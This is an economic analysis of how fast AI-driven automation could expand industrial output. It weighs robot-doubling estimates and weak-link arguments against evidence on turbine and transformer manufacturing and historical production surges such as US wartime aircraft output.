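Like Binder, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar arrived at an estimate of about a year in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note. They used two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double their own number with present physical technology.

The first estimate compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests that this capital could double in two years. Running the factories at night would speed this up, and Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

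Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would earn about $240,000 a year and cost about $100,000, so it would cover its cost in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, on the assumption that the factory will stay in use for a decade. If robots are to double every few months, somebody has to build new factories just as often, and each robot has to cover far more of a factory's cost because there is so little time to recover the money. Allowing for this and for the expense of building in a hurry, Davidson and Hadshar get one to two years. Subtracting the wages of engineers and managers whom AI would replace reduces that to about one year.

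The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. They put less weight on the second method. Their final judgement is more cautious than either calculation: they expect the first doublings to take on the order of a few years. When estimating how far the process could accelerate, they warn that some other kind of capital, such as infrastructure, could hold robots back if its costs fell more slowly.

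In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. Physical bottlenecks in production were among the few matters they left open. Binder's work reduces the doubt about bottlenecks for an economy that has had time to rebuild itself, but much less for the first few years, when shortages of particular machines would matter most.

### A scarce machine in a broad industry

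The tables group many products together. Even in the version with 398 industries, Binder had to use capital requirements for about 70 broader groups, so a transformer plant is assumed to need as much equipment per dollar of output as a washing-machine factory. The transition model puts both in the same industry, so the planner can in effect turn washing-machine capacity into transformer capacity immediately. The model also includes EUV lithography machines in its machinery industry, although the United States has no manufacturer of them.

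The long-run rate, by contrast, tends to be lower when industries are grouped coarsely. It falls from 0.61 to 0.57 when the 398 industries are combined into 71, because averaging hides the parts of an industry that could grow fastest. Binder can therefore fairly say that his long-run figures do not benefit from the lack of detail, though his figures for the early years probably do.

A reader raised this problem under Binder's first post, using advanced semiconductors as the example, and suggested that doubling their production every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a part of the necessary capital to hold back an economy already organised for growth, and that such an economy can make up for long lead times by building a larger industry. He conceded that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector, since he had not looked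 into it in detail. The reader, unconvinced, answered that everything depends on whether much higher spending can expand such a complex industry quickly. Chips might be the bottleneck at the fourth doubling, even if they are not at the first.

The reader seems to me to have the stronger argument about the early years. An item's share of total capital measures how many resources it would take to make more of it, and Binder is probably right that the economy could spare those resources for chips or transformers. But the share doesn't measure how soon extra resources would produce extra machines. If a machine has no substitute and its stock grows only 10% a year, an economy that needs a fixed number of those machines per unit of output will eventually grow only 10% a year too.

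An input's share of costs can also change drastically when conditions do. Cochrane (2023), in *Papers*, describes research on how shocks spread between firms that buy from one another. When inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is little use without the others, a large enough shock makes whichever input has risen most in price dominate each firm's costs. An input that is 1% of costs today could be most of the cost in an economy that is trying to double every year. Firms would then have a strong reason to make more of it or design it out, which would help bring its price back down. How fast that happens depends on the particular machines and can't be determined from a table of industries.

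People who know a particular industry can be much more pessimistic. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by a writer who claims expertise in manufacturing, estimates the effect of AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Even if humanoid robots arrived the day after such AI, annual growth in chip production would rise only from 7% to between 8.4 and 9.1%, and growth in advanced chip production from 14% to between 16.8 and 18.2%.

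This forecast covers only the next two or three years, and electricity output would not have doubled by then in Binder's scenario either. But his machinery industry would have grown several-fold, and it is hard to see how it could while chipmakers, whose products go into nearly all machinery, grew by less than 10% a year. Either the forecast or Binder's scenario, or both, is badly wrong about how quickly a complicated factory can be copied.

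### Planning and haste

Binder's planner knows what the economy will need and doesn't worry about idle plants. Real manufacturers do worry about them, which probably explains much of the caution of today's turbine and transformer makers.

Under full automation, manufacturers would have less reason to hesitate before building another factory. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. A manufacturer who expects to recover an investment within a year or two has little reason to fear a slump in ten years. Investing less would also mean falling behind competitors. If two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything at a rate of 0.8 while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

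I find Binder's argument persuasive that these incentives would make firms want to expand, but firms would still lack the planner's knowledge of which parts will run short. A maker of transformer bushings (the insulated fittings that carry current through the tank wall) could be eager to expand and still add capacity in the wrong year. In a real industrial boom, some capital would stand unfinished or idle for lack of other inputs, and the model leaves out that loss.

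The input-output calculation also leaves out the extra cost of building faster. According to Forethought's note, for robots to double in five months, new factories would have to go up within weeks, perhaps fifty times faster than today, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar expect the extra cost to be small at a doubling time of about two years.

The formula suggests that an economy growing at a rate *g* gains by paying up to *e^(gΔT)* times the normal price to receive a machine *ΔT* years sooner. In the toy economy with a two-year build delay, *g* is 0.38, so it would be worth paying up to 46% more to save a year. A firm that can borrow at 5% would pay only about 5% more. Today's build times were therefore chosen by firms for which a year's delay costs little. They may be much longer than engineers could achieve, although some steps, such as drying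 a transformer's insulation, would not go much faster at any price.

The same arithmetic limits the gains from better techniques. In a later part of his series, Binder estimates that cheaper, shorter-lived factories and other changes of method would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling in four to eight months. He notes that delays matter more at such speeds. In the one-good version with a two-year delay, doubling the machines' yield from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54. To double every few months, an economy would need to build almost everything within weeks.

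### Weak links

Most economists would first question the assumption of full automation. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that weak links restrain explosive growth. They divide production into tasks and find that, in American data, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kind of work. Automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. The tasks that remain with people improve slowly, and if production needs all of them, these weak links hold back the rest.

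A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that tasks making up a share *α* of all costs become free, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Output then rises at most by a factor of

$$M = \left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *σ* measures how easily one task can stand in for another and is below 1 when tasks are complements. If *σ* is one half, automating half of all work can at most double output, however good the machines become. Automating 95% can raise it twentyfold. If *σ* is one quarter, the limits are about 1.3 and 2.7, so with poor substitutes even very broad automation falls far short of an explosion.

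Binder answers that people would do more of the other tasks. If people have to keep doing one task in twenty, everyone whose job has disappeared can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers. Twentyfold growth is more than four doublings, enough for several years of explosive growth, and Binder expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

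This reply is good when many people can quickly learn the remaining work. It is less good for high-voltage testing or winding large coils, which take years to learn and which few people have experience doing. The share of tasks left to people also matters. If it is one in five, production can grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings. We can't tell from Jones and Tonetti's history or Binder's tables which tasks will be hard for AI, and the answer for an equipment factory may be quite different from the answer for the whole economy.

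Truly full automation leaves no such tasks, so the weak-links argument then applies only to scarce machines and materials. Binder concludes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. I think he is mostly right about an economy that has finished its transition, because realistic build delays and savings lower his growth rate but leave it far above 3%. But his calculation assumes full automation, so it is not evidence of how probable that is. In reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo similarly argues that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

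## How fast equipment output is growing, and the case that this is a ceiling

If the largest makers keep to their plans, gas turbine output will grow by roughly 10 to 20% a year over the next few years. That is fast for heavy industry, but explosive growth would require equipment makers to grow by more than 30% a year at the start. On the ceiling view, industry is already growing nearly as fast as it can.

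### Turbines

GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030, which is growth of 11% a year. At that rate, output would double in nearly seven years. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, reports that Siemens Energy expected to deliver 15 or 16 GW this year after adding capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025, and that it plans capacity for 15 more turbines.

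Siemens Energy's revenue gives another rough measure. In the quarter to September 2026, its gas division's revenue rose 34.9% from a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Siemens Energy Q4 Profit, Revenue Rise* (2026). Higher prices account for part of this increase. If the prices of what it delivered rose 10 to 20% over the year, as prices in GE Vernova's new contracts did, the division supplied 12 to 23% more equipment and service. A single quarter may also be unrepresentative. Over the full fiscal year, comparable revenue for the whole company rose 15.5%, and management expects another 14 to 16% next year, according to cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf*.

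Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has the most ambitious plan. In late August 2025 its chief executive said the company aimed to double its turbine production capacity within two years (The Japan Times, 2025). A year later the company still aimed to double its 2024 capacity, and its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, told analysts that the expansion was "progressing smoothly", according to Utility Dive. If it reaches that goal in 2027, its capacity will have grown 26% a year since 2024.

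Reuters reported on 9 November 2026 that the investment bank Jefferies estimates all makers' combined capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, rising to 87 GW in 2028, against demand of 129 GW.

| | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, planned output | 2026–2030 | 11% | 6.8 |
| Siemens Energy, expected revenue | fiscal 2027 | 14–16% | 4.7–5.3 |
| Mitsubishi, planned capacity | 2024–2027 | 26% | 3.0 |
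| All makers, capacity (Jefferies) | 2026–2028 | 11–20% | 3.7–6.4 |

These are mostly plans and forecasts, and deliveries may fall short. World capacity would have to grow about 41% a year from the middle of its present range to meet the demand that Jefferies expects by 2028.

Siemens Energy expects annual gas turbine additions of 110 to 120 GW worldwide in the coming years, including 70 to 80 GW that would come even without data centres, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the figures from Jefferies, which thinks the factories cannot make that much. Siemens Energy may be counting orders, or including makers that Jefferies leaves out. If its forecast is for completed turbines and is right, world output is growing much faster than the table suggests.

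### Transformers

The growth of transformer output is harder to measure, because makers mostly announce factories and report sales by value. In September 2026 Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Mississippi that will start production in 2029. GE Vernova took over the transformer maker Prolec's factories in February and expects its investments there to raise output materially in 2028, according to MarketBeat.

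With three years between announcement and production, makers have to commit to new capacity long before they need it. If output is to grow at a continuous rate *g*, and a new factory takes *T* years from decision to production, the capacity that makers start each year, as a share of what they already have, is

$$a = g\,e^{gT}$$

If *T* is three years, growing 11% a year requires starting new capacity equal to 14% of existing capacity each year, and growing 30% a year requires 58%. At the 30% rate, an industry would start about one new factory each year for every two it already runs.

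Siemens Energy's grid division, which makes transformers and switchgear, increased its revenue by 38.7% in the quarter to September. GE Vernova expects its grid equipment prices to rise by a high single-digit percentage this year. If Siemens Energy's prices rose by 10%, its equipment output grew by about 26%, which is close to the pace of explosive growth. Large grid projects bring in revenue unevenly, so one strong quarter is weak evidence, but several more like it would weaken the case for a ceiling.

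### What the higher prices have bought

American power transformers cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019. Most of the increase probably came by 2024, since Wood Mackenzie put transformer prices that year at 70 to 75% above their 2020 level. The firm expected new factories to affect supply in 2025 at the earliest. If they did so that year, and transformer output then grew 10 to 15% a year for two years instead of growing 3% a year with the economy, output at the end of 2026 would be 14 to 25% higher than without the boom.

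The growth rate in this estimate comes from the turbine makers, so it is only a rough guide. It implies a low price elasticity of supply, which measures how strongly output responds to price:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(\text{output ratio})}{\ln(\text{price ratio})}$$

For transformers, *ε* is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the figure for turbines is similar. John Ketchum, chief executive of the American power company NextEra, said in March 2025 that turbine prices had tripled in a few years (McDonnell 2025, *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom*). If the tripling brings the one-third increase in capacity that Jefferies expects by 2028, the elasticity is about 0.3. Ketchum was using the price to argue for renewable power, so he may have picked a high figure. If prices only doubled, the elasticity is 0.4.

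With a supply elasticity of 0.3, the price would have to rise tenfold for output to double. An economy that needed output to double every two and a half years could not sustain a tenfold price increase each time.

But most of the price increase covered the makers' higher costs. Wood Mackenzie estimates that margins on power transformers have quadrupled since 2020, to about 20% of the cost of a unit. If that means a rise from 5% to 20%, then a transformer that sold for $100 in 2020 sold for about $172 in 2024, and the maker's margin went from $5 to $34. The maker's costs, including steel, copper and wages, went from $95 to $138, a rise of 45%. Relative to those costs, the price rose only 19%, and 14 to 25% more output is an ordinary response to a rise of that size.

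A supporter of the ceiling view could answer that the $138 also reflects a shortage. If winding wire and electrical steel cost more because their makers can't keep up either, then most of the price increase went to those suppliers, and their output hasn't grown enough to bring costs back down. That is possible, but general inflation and higher wages account for some of the 45%, and Wood Mackenzie notes that steel and copper prices had stabilised by 2024.

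### The case for a ceiling

The customers for this equipment include some of the richest companies in the world. Bill Newsom, the head of Mitsubishi's American power business, told McDonnell that turbine orders in North and South America rose fivefold between 2023 and 2024, and would have risen sevenfold if the makers had had the capacity. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said in June 2026 that customers pay a premium for faster delivery and care more about speed than efficiency. If money and urgency were enough to make output jump, it should have done so by now.

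A new factory also needs scarce materials. Transformer cores are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which loses little energy when the magnetic field reverses. Only one company in North America, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes this steel for transformers. Amorphous steel can replace it in some units, but requires different production lines. American regulators proposed efficiency rules that would have moved nearly 95% of distribution transformers to amorphous cores. The industry would have had to build all the extra lines from scratch and redesign thousands of products, which would have taken years. The final rules let three quarters of the market keep using grain-oriented steel.

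Turbine makers have similar trouble. Tim Holt, a board member at Siemens Energy, told McDonnell that shortages of labour and specialised components were holding back production. There were also too few qualified contractors to install the turbines that arrived.

A surge in orders is even larger for the firms that supply the equipment makers. If turbine makers normally expand their stock of machinery by 3% a year and replace another 5%, tripling their output in three years raises their yearly purchases from 8% of the stock to 49%, a sixfold increase. The machine makers know that orders will collapse once output has tripled and growth returns to normal, so they have even more reason than the turbine makers to distrust a boom.

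The delays can also add up. If a turbine maker, its casting supplier and the supplier's furnace builder each need three years to expand, the new capacity is ready in three years when they all start together, but in nine when each waits for firm orders from the company it supplies before starting.

Construction labour is another limit as long as people do the work. Patel and Dean (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, report that a 1.2 GW data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, has a workforce of more than 5,000. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so Patel and Dean think higher pay could attract enough people for a few years. Continuing to attract enough workers would be much harder if construction doubled every two and a half years.

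Expanding quickly also raises costs. Economists often assume that the extra cost, from overtime, rework and new staff who are still learning, rises with the square of the speed. The extra cost of growing 30% a year would then be nine times that of growing 10% a year, or three times as much per unit of new capacity. Rich buyers could afford that, but mistakes discovered only after delivery are a more serious cost. Siemens Energy rapidly expanded its wind turbine production, and the breakdowns that followed cost it billions of dollars. Holt blamed the speed of the expansion, and said of gas turbines that "we cannot afford to have another hiccup."

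On this view, output can double, but it takes five to seven years because every company in the chain has to hire, train, build and check its work. Removing one shortage helps little while the others remain.

The case for a ceiling is strongest for specialised inputs such as electrical steel and turbine castings, and weaker for machine tools. By mid-2026 GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. Carmakers and aircraft makers buy many of the same kinds of machine, so one industry can grow several-fold without using up the supply. If every industry grew at 30% a year, however, they would all be bidding for the same machines.

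### Epoch AI on longer lead times

Epoch AI, an American research institute that tracks trends in AI, made a related argument in 2025 about the computing power of AI companies. It starts from two observations. Investors do not put up a trillion dollars at once. They pay for one stage, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each larger stage also takes longer, because the company has to build things that it used to rent or buy:

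| What the company has to do | Investment | Time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning an AI system and putting it to use. At the time, OpenAI had somewhat more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

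Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the longer lead times alone would delay the date by less than two years. The rest of the five-year delay comes from assuming that delays accumulate from one stage to the next. That assumption is reasonable if investors wait to see whether each stage succeeds before paying for the next, but less so if they trust forecasts. Epoch AI notes that better measures of AI's economic value could make this wait unnecessary, and that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years.

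Even the slower path, from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, is growth of about 52% a year, so very fast growth can happen while lead times lengthen. This doesn't show that the whole economy could grow at that rate, because OpenAI would be drawing on an economy far larger than itself.

The lead times may also stop lengthening. They grow in the table because a company that outgrows other people's spare capacity has to create its own, and a new chip factory is the last step of that kind. A company that then needed ten times as much would need ten factories, which could be built side by side in the same time as one unless builders and tool makers ran short. Epoch AI's argument is therefore good evidence about the next few years of AI investment. Beyond that, it depends on how fast the suppliers can expand, which the two views disagree about.

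### Holding back by choice

Patel and Dean think suppliers could expand much faster if someone paid them enough. At normal margins, a turbine or transformer factory is worth building only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years. Executives at these companies do not expect AI to transform the economy, and they remember the turbine bust of the early 2000s. If Patel and Dean are right, the growth of output reflects how much cautious firms want to build rather than how much they could.

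The argument rests on how little the equipment costs compared with what it makes possible. Patel and Dean estimate that the three big turbine makers will earn $100 billion over five years from about 100 GW of turbines, while their combined capital spending across all their divisions is about $5 billion a year. If data-centre companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that spending. Power generation would rise from about 7% to 14% of the cost of a data centre, which a company with idle chips might gladly pay. The 100 GW estimate was too low, since GE Vernova alone plans to make more than that by 2030, but selling more turbines only increases the extra revenue from a higher price.

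The makers described their motives to McDonnell in March 2025 much as Patel and Dean do. Newsom expected much of the forecast demand never to appear, because data centres would become more efficient and other power sources would compete. He also thought technology companies were reserving turbines they would not need. He planned to raise production by about 30%, which he admitted was less than current demand required. Holt said the industry had been through at least two recent boom-and-bust cycles, and that it was hard to commit hundreds of millions of dollars on a gut feeling about AI.

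Between March and August 2025, Mitsubishi raised its planned capacity increase from 30% to 100%. The supply of castings and skilled workers can hardly have improved that much in that time. The company had changed its view of demand, so the earlier target was at least partly a choice.

Higher margins should have made expansion more attractive to other makers too. On the transformer figures above, the margin per unit is nearly seven times what it was in 2020, while a new plant probably costs about 50% more. An investment that would have taken 20 years to pay for itself at the old margin would now take a little over four. But the margin is high only because transformers are scarce. If every maker expanded, it would shrink before the new plants had paid for themselves, so even firms that are sure of the demand may hold back for fear that their competitors will expand too.

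The three companies that dominate the turbine market may also profit from scarcity. GE Vernova has roughly 30% of world turbine capacity on the Jefferies estimate, so if it made 10% more turbines, world supply would rise by about 3%. Suppose the price then fell 6%, since buyers who need power will pay almost anything for it and a small surplus can lower the price a lot. GE Vernova's turbine revenue would rise only about 3% while its costs rose 10%. With a profit margin of 19%, about what its power segment earns before depreciation, interest and tax, its profit would fall by a quarter. While customers are queuing for years, extra turbines would probably sell at today's price, and the loss would come only after the queue had gone. But a new factory would still have to operate then, and the three companies can anticipate the loss.

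### Prepayment, floor space and suppliers

Newsom told McDonnell that long-term supply contracts would make it easier to persuade shareholders to pay for expansion, but that technology companies had not offered any. Buyers have since made some commitments. SoftBank has paid GE Vernova in advance, and other customers have paid to reserve slots as far ahead as 2032. Even so, Strazik has announced no target above 30 GW a year, and Jaffe reports that an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that even the 30 GW depends on future orders becoming firm.

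This is a problem for Patel and Dean's explanation. In September 2026 Strazik called demand "very strong and durable" and expected the 2030s to be a better decade for the company than the 2020s, according to Asianet Newsable's *GEV Stock Gains After CEO Signals 'Durable Demand'*. If he believed that, he would have little reason to stop at 11% a year unless something else stood in the way, since the company has plenty of cash and its customers pay years in advance. He might be more confident in front of investors than when planning factories, and the company's large share buybacks suggest that he is. Siemens Energy, which also reports no weakness in demand, plans up to €9 billion of additional buybacks by 2030.

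Doubts about demand also have some basis. In November 2026 SoftBank reported a loss connected with changes to its equipment purchases, and GE Vernova's share price fell sharply, according to HeadTopics' *GE VERNOVA*. Siemens Energy's shares had fallen on fears of stricter AI regulation in the United States, and its chief executive, Christian Bruch, reminded investors that data centres are only part of its business.

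Floor space does not seem to limit GE Vernova. Strazik says most of the extra capacity for 30 GW will fit into the company's existing factories. About 80% of the equipment for the expansion should be in place by the end of 2027, and new machines take six to twelve months to reach their planned output. If output depended only on the machines, GE Vernova would be making about 28 GW of turbines a year by the end of 2028. The announced plan implies roughly 25 or 26 GW. The difference might come from the last few machines, from caution, or from the parts and people that the new machines need. At 28 GW, growth would be about 16% a year, which is above 11% but still about half of what explosive growth requires.

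The evidence on suppliers fits the ceiling view better. In October GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes bushings and coils for high-voltage equipment and employs more than 3,000 people at 11 sites, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B*. That is nearly twice what the three turbine makers together spend on capital in a year, by Patel and Dean's figures. Trench has its own profits and customers, so GE Vernova may want it mainly for reasons other than scarce parts. But buying a supplier doesn't in itself increase the world's supply of bushings, and if GE Vernova wanted Trench partly to secure its own supply, other manufacturers may find bushings harder to get.

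Staff numbers are also rising more slowly than sales. Siemens Energy employed 108,000 people at the end of September 2026, about 5,000 (5%) more than a year before, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Energietechnik*. Its revenue grew 15.5%. Higher prices account for part of the difference, and fuller use of existing factories probably accounts for much of the rest. Once those factories are fully used, output can grow 15% a year only if the workforce grows faster or each worker produces much more.

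The three turbine makers share many suppliers and face the same customers, yet Mitsubishi plans to grow more than twice as fast as GE Vernova. A shared physical limit alone would not explain this difference, so at least one of them is probably growing more slowly than it could. But the three might not all be able to match Mitsubishi at once. One maker can double its output in three years by outbidding the others for castings and skilled workers, but if all three tried, the suppliers would have to double their output too.

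## How fast capital goods output has risen in earlier surges

American aircraft makers and their suppliers of machine tools and aluminium all expanded at once during the Second World War, and output grew several times as fast as explosive growth would require. The evidence from the turbine boom around 2000, chip packaging, Chinese transformers and artillery shells is more mixed.

### American rearmament, 1940 to 1944

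American factories made 24.6 million pounds of military airframes in 1940 and 1,101 million in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. That is a 45-fold rise, or 159% a year. The number of aeroplanes rose less, because the later ones were heavier. The official statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment* show military deliveries rising from 6,028 to 95,272, which is still a doubling every year.

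In the summer of 1940, aircraft manufacturers were as cautious as turbine makers are now. Congress had just lowered the limit on profits from aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%, and the companies refused to sign. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the history, the War Department had contracts for 33 planes seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000. The companies said that tax rules would make them write off new factories over 16 to 20 years, even though the emergency might last less than five.

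That October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants within five years. Many companies and banks still thought the risk was too great. The government then built most of the new plants itself and let the companies run them. It paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding the industry and converting other factories.

The expansion also had a head start because British and French buyers had paid for new American plants before the US government did. Their orders roughly quadrupled US capacity to make aircraft engines. According to the history's estimate, this money brought the peak of production forward by as much as a year.

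Some of the increase came from existing plants. Most aircraft factories ran little more than one shift in 1938. Carmakers took on much of the engine work after the US government curtailed civilian production. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944) reports that half the workers in engine plants were under car-industry management when employment there peaked.

Output per worker also rose, from 21 pounds of airframe a month in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Longer hours explain part of the rise in 1941. Later gains came mainly from moving assembly lines, better tools and tasks simple enough for people who had never worked in a factory. Boeing needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

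Building planes in a hurry had drawbacks. The assembly lines turned out standard models, which more than 45,000 workers at separate modification centres then altered for particular theatres of war. Manufacturers also neglected spare parts to meet their targets for complete planes. In the summer of 1941, the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. A utility that expects a transformer to run for decades could hardly accept such a shortage of spare parts.

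Suppliers expanded nearly as fast as the aircraft makers. Machine-tool deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives the toolmakers' association's figure for 1941 output, which was $775 million. By either figure, the value of output about doubled each year, although higher prices may account for a little of the increase. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* puts aluminium output at the end of 1943 at six times its 1939 level, which is growth of about 57% a year.

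There were still severe shortages. Almost every major aircraft company blamed delays on a lack of machine tools at some point between 1940 and 1943. A new plant in Omaha, due to be ready at the start of 1942, had only half its tools by then. Aluminium became the main worry next, followed by labour late in 1943. But the industry had most of its tools by the end of 1942, and the aluminium shortage was largely over by the autumn of 1943. Aircraft output grew every year during this period. Shortages at one supplier after another therefore need not hold growth below 30% a year, provided that each supplier can expand quickly.

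Expanding management was harder. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, nearly doubling their staff every year. According to one study cited in the official history, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion. Siemens Energy, by comparison, increased its staff by 5% in its latest financial year.

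The whole metalworking sector, which includes vehicles, machinery and weapons, is a better guide to what industry in general can do than aircraft, which began as a small industry. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, put American metalworking output at 83 in 1939 and 382 in 1944, with 1929 as 100. Output therefore grew 36% a year for five years. The sector was still in a slump in 1939, but recovery explains only a small part of the rise, because output passed its 1929 level in 1940 and more than tripled after that. Ristuccia and Tooze call the American growth "capital-saving", meaning that output rose faster than the stock of machines.

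Machinery makers reached peak output before the industries they supplied. U.S. machine-tool output peaked in 1942, according to American Machinist, two years before aircraft output did. Toolmakers built more machines between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous forty years, and factories needed few more. About half of U.S. aluminium ingot capacity closed during 1944, and metalworking output fell by a quarter the next year. A congressional committee reported that the machine-tool industry was depressed just before the Korean War and then had to find skilled workers again.

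### The turbine boom and bust

The turbine bust that makes today's manufacturers cautious followed a boom in the United States. *Footnote to History*, an account of the turbine business, puts annual sales of gas turbines at more than 60 GW at the height of the boom, compared with a peak of 9 to 10 GW in the mid-1980s. Independent power companies placed many of the orders. Manufacturers rationed factory space and required reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits, much as GE Vernova does now.

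These figures are for sales, and buyers sometimes cancel orders, so output rose by less. The bust gives a rough idea of how much turbine deliveries had grown. In July 2002, GE (2002) forecast that American orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more within two years. An 80% fall would mean shipments had been five times their later level. If that later level was close to the 1998 level, shipments to American buyers had grown about 50% a year for four years.

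World output probably grew more slowly, because makers could serve American customers by sending fewer turbines elsewhere. They also had some spare capacity at the start. Production reached a high in 1996, fell in each of the next two years, and then grew strongly in 1999 and 2000, according to Forecast International's *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market*.

The turbine boom ended quickly. In December 2001, GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts that turbine orders might decline a little in 2002, as Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001) reported. Seven months later, the company was planning to cut about 2,500 jobs, mostly in turbine production. The deposits partly protected GE against cancelled orders, but not against a lack of new ones. Worldwide turbine orders did not return to their 2002 level until 2024, when they reached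 almost 60 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report*.

A manufacturer that expanded to meet demand in 2001 could therefore have waited more than twenty years for demand to be that strong again. This helps explain why manufacturers are cautious today, and it supports the transient view's explanation of slow growth. Some of the present expansion may also be only recovery. Jefferies estimates the makers' current capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, which is about what they sold annually at the height of the earlier boom.

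### Advanced chip packaging

An AI processor needs memory chips mounted very close to it, so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, mounts them using a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Since the AI boom began, customers have wanted more of this packaging than TSMC could supply.

TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month in late 2023, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report*, which relies on unnamed supply-chain sources. TSMC planned to expand that capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026*. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, reported higher forecasts. It described capacity as doubling in both 2024 and 2025 and cited an estimate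 of 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month for 2026. A few months later, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gave 90,000 for the end of 2026.

Capacity will have grown 82% a year for three years if the lowest of these forecasts for 2026 is right, and doubled each year if the highest is. Forecasters disagreed even about the end of 2025, for which DIGITIMES expected a little over 65,000 wafers a month and TrendForce's source expected 80,000. The safest figure is the growth rate in TSMC's own plan, which is still twice the pace of explosive growth.

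TSMC paid for the expansion and took the risk that demand would fade. Its gross margin on packaging was slightly below the company's average, but without the packaging it could not have sold as many AI chips. It ordered machines more than a year ahead and bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux instead of building everything from scratch.

The boom has not ended, so nobody knows yet whether TSMC has overbuilt. Packaging could also grow more easily than turbine making because it was a small activity inside a very large company that already had engineers, customers and money, and its demand for cleanrooms and machines was modest compared with what the chip industry was already buying.

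### Chinese transformers

China makes more than half of the world's transformers, so comparing its manufacturers with Western ones could show whether the Western ones are unusually slow. Chinese manufacturers face the same foreign demand. Chinese transformer exports grew 36% in 2025, to 64.6 billion yuan (about $9 billion), according to customs data reported in *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026).

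The average price of an exported unit rose by about a third in the same year, so the number of units grew by only about 2%, from roughly 308,000 to 315,000. If the mix of products stayed the same, almost all of the increase in export value came from higher prices. But the average unit cost only about $28,000, so most units were small. If China had exported 300 more large transformers than the year before, at $3 million each, those alone would have raised the value of exports by about 14% while hardly changing the number of units. The real increase in electrical capacity was therefore between very little and about a third.

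Exports can also rise quickly without any new factories. Chinese transformer output was worth more than 300 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026). Makers could have supplied the additional 17 billion yuan of exports, less than 6% of that output, by diverting transformers from customers at home.

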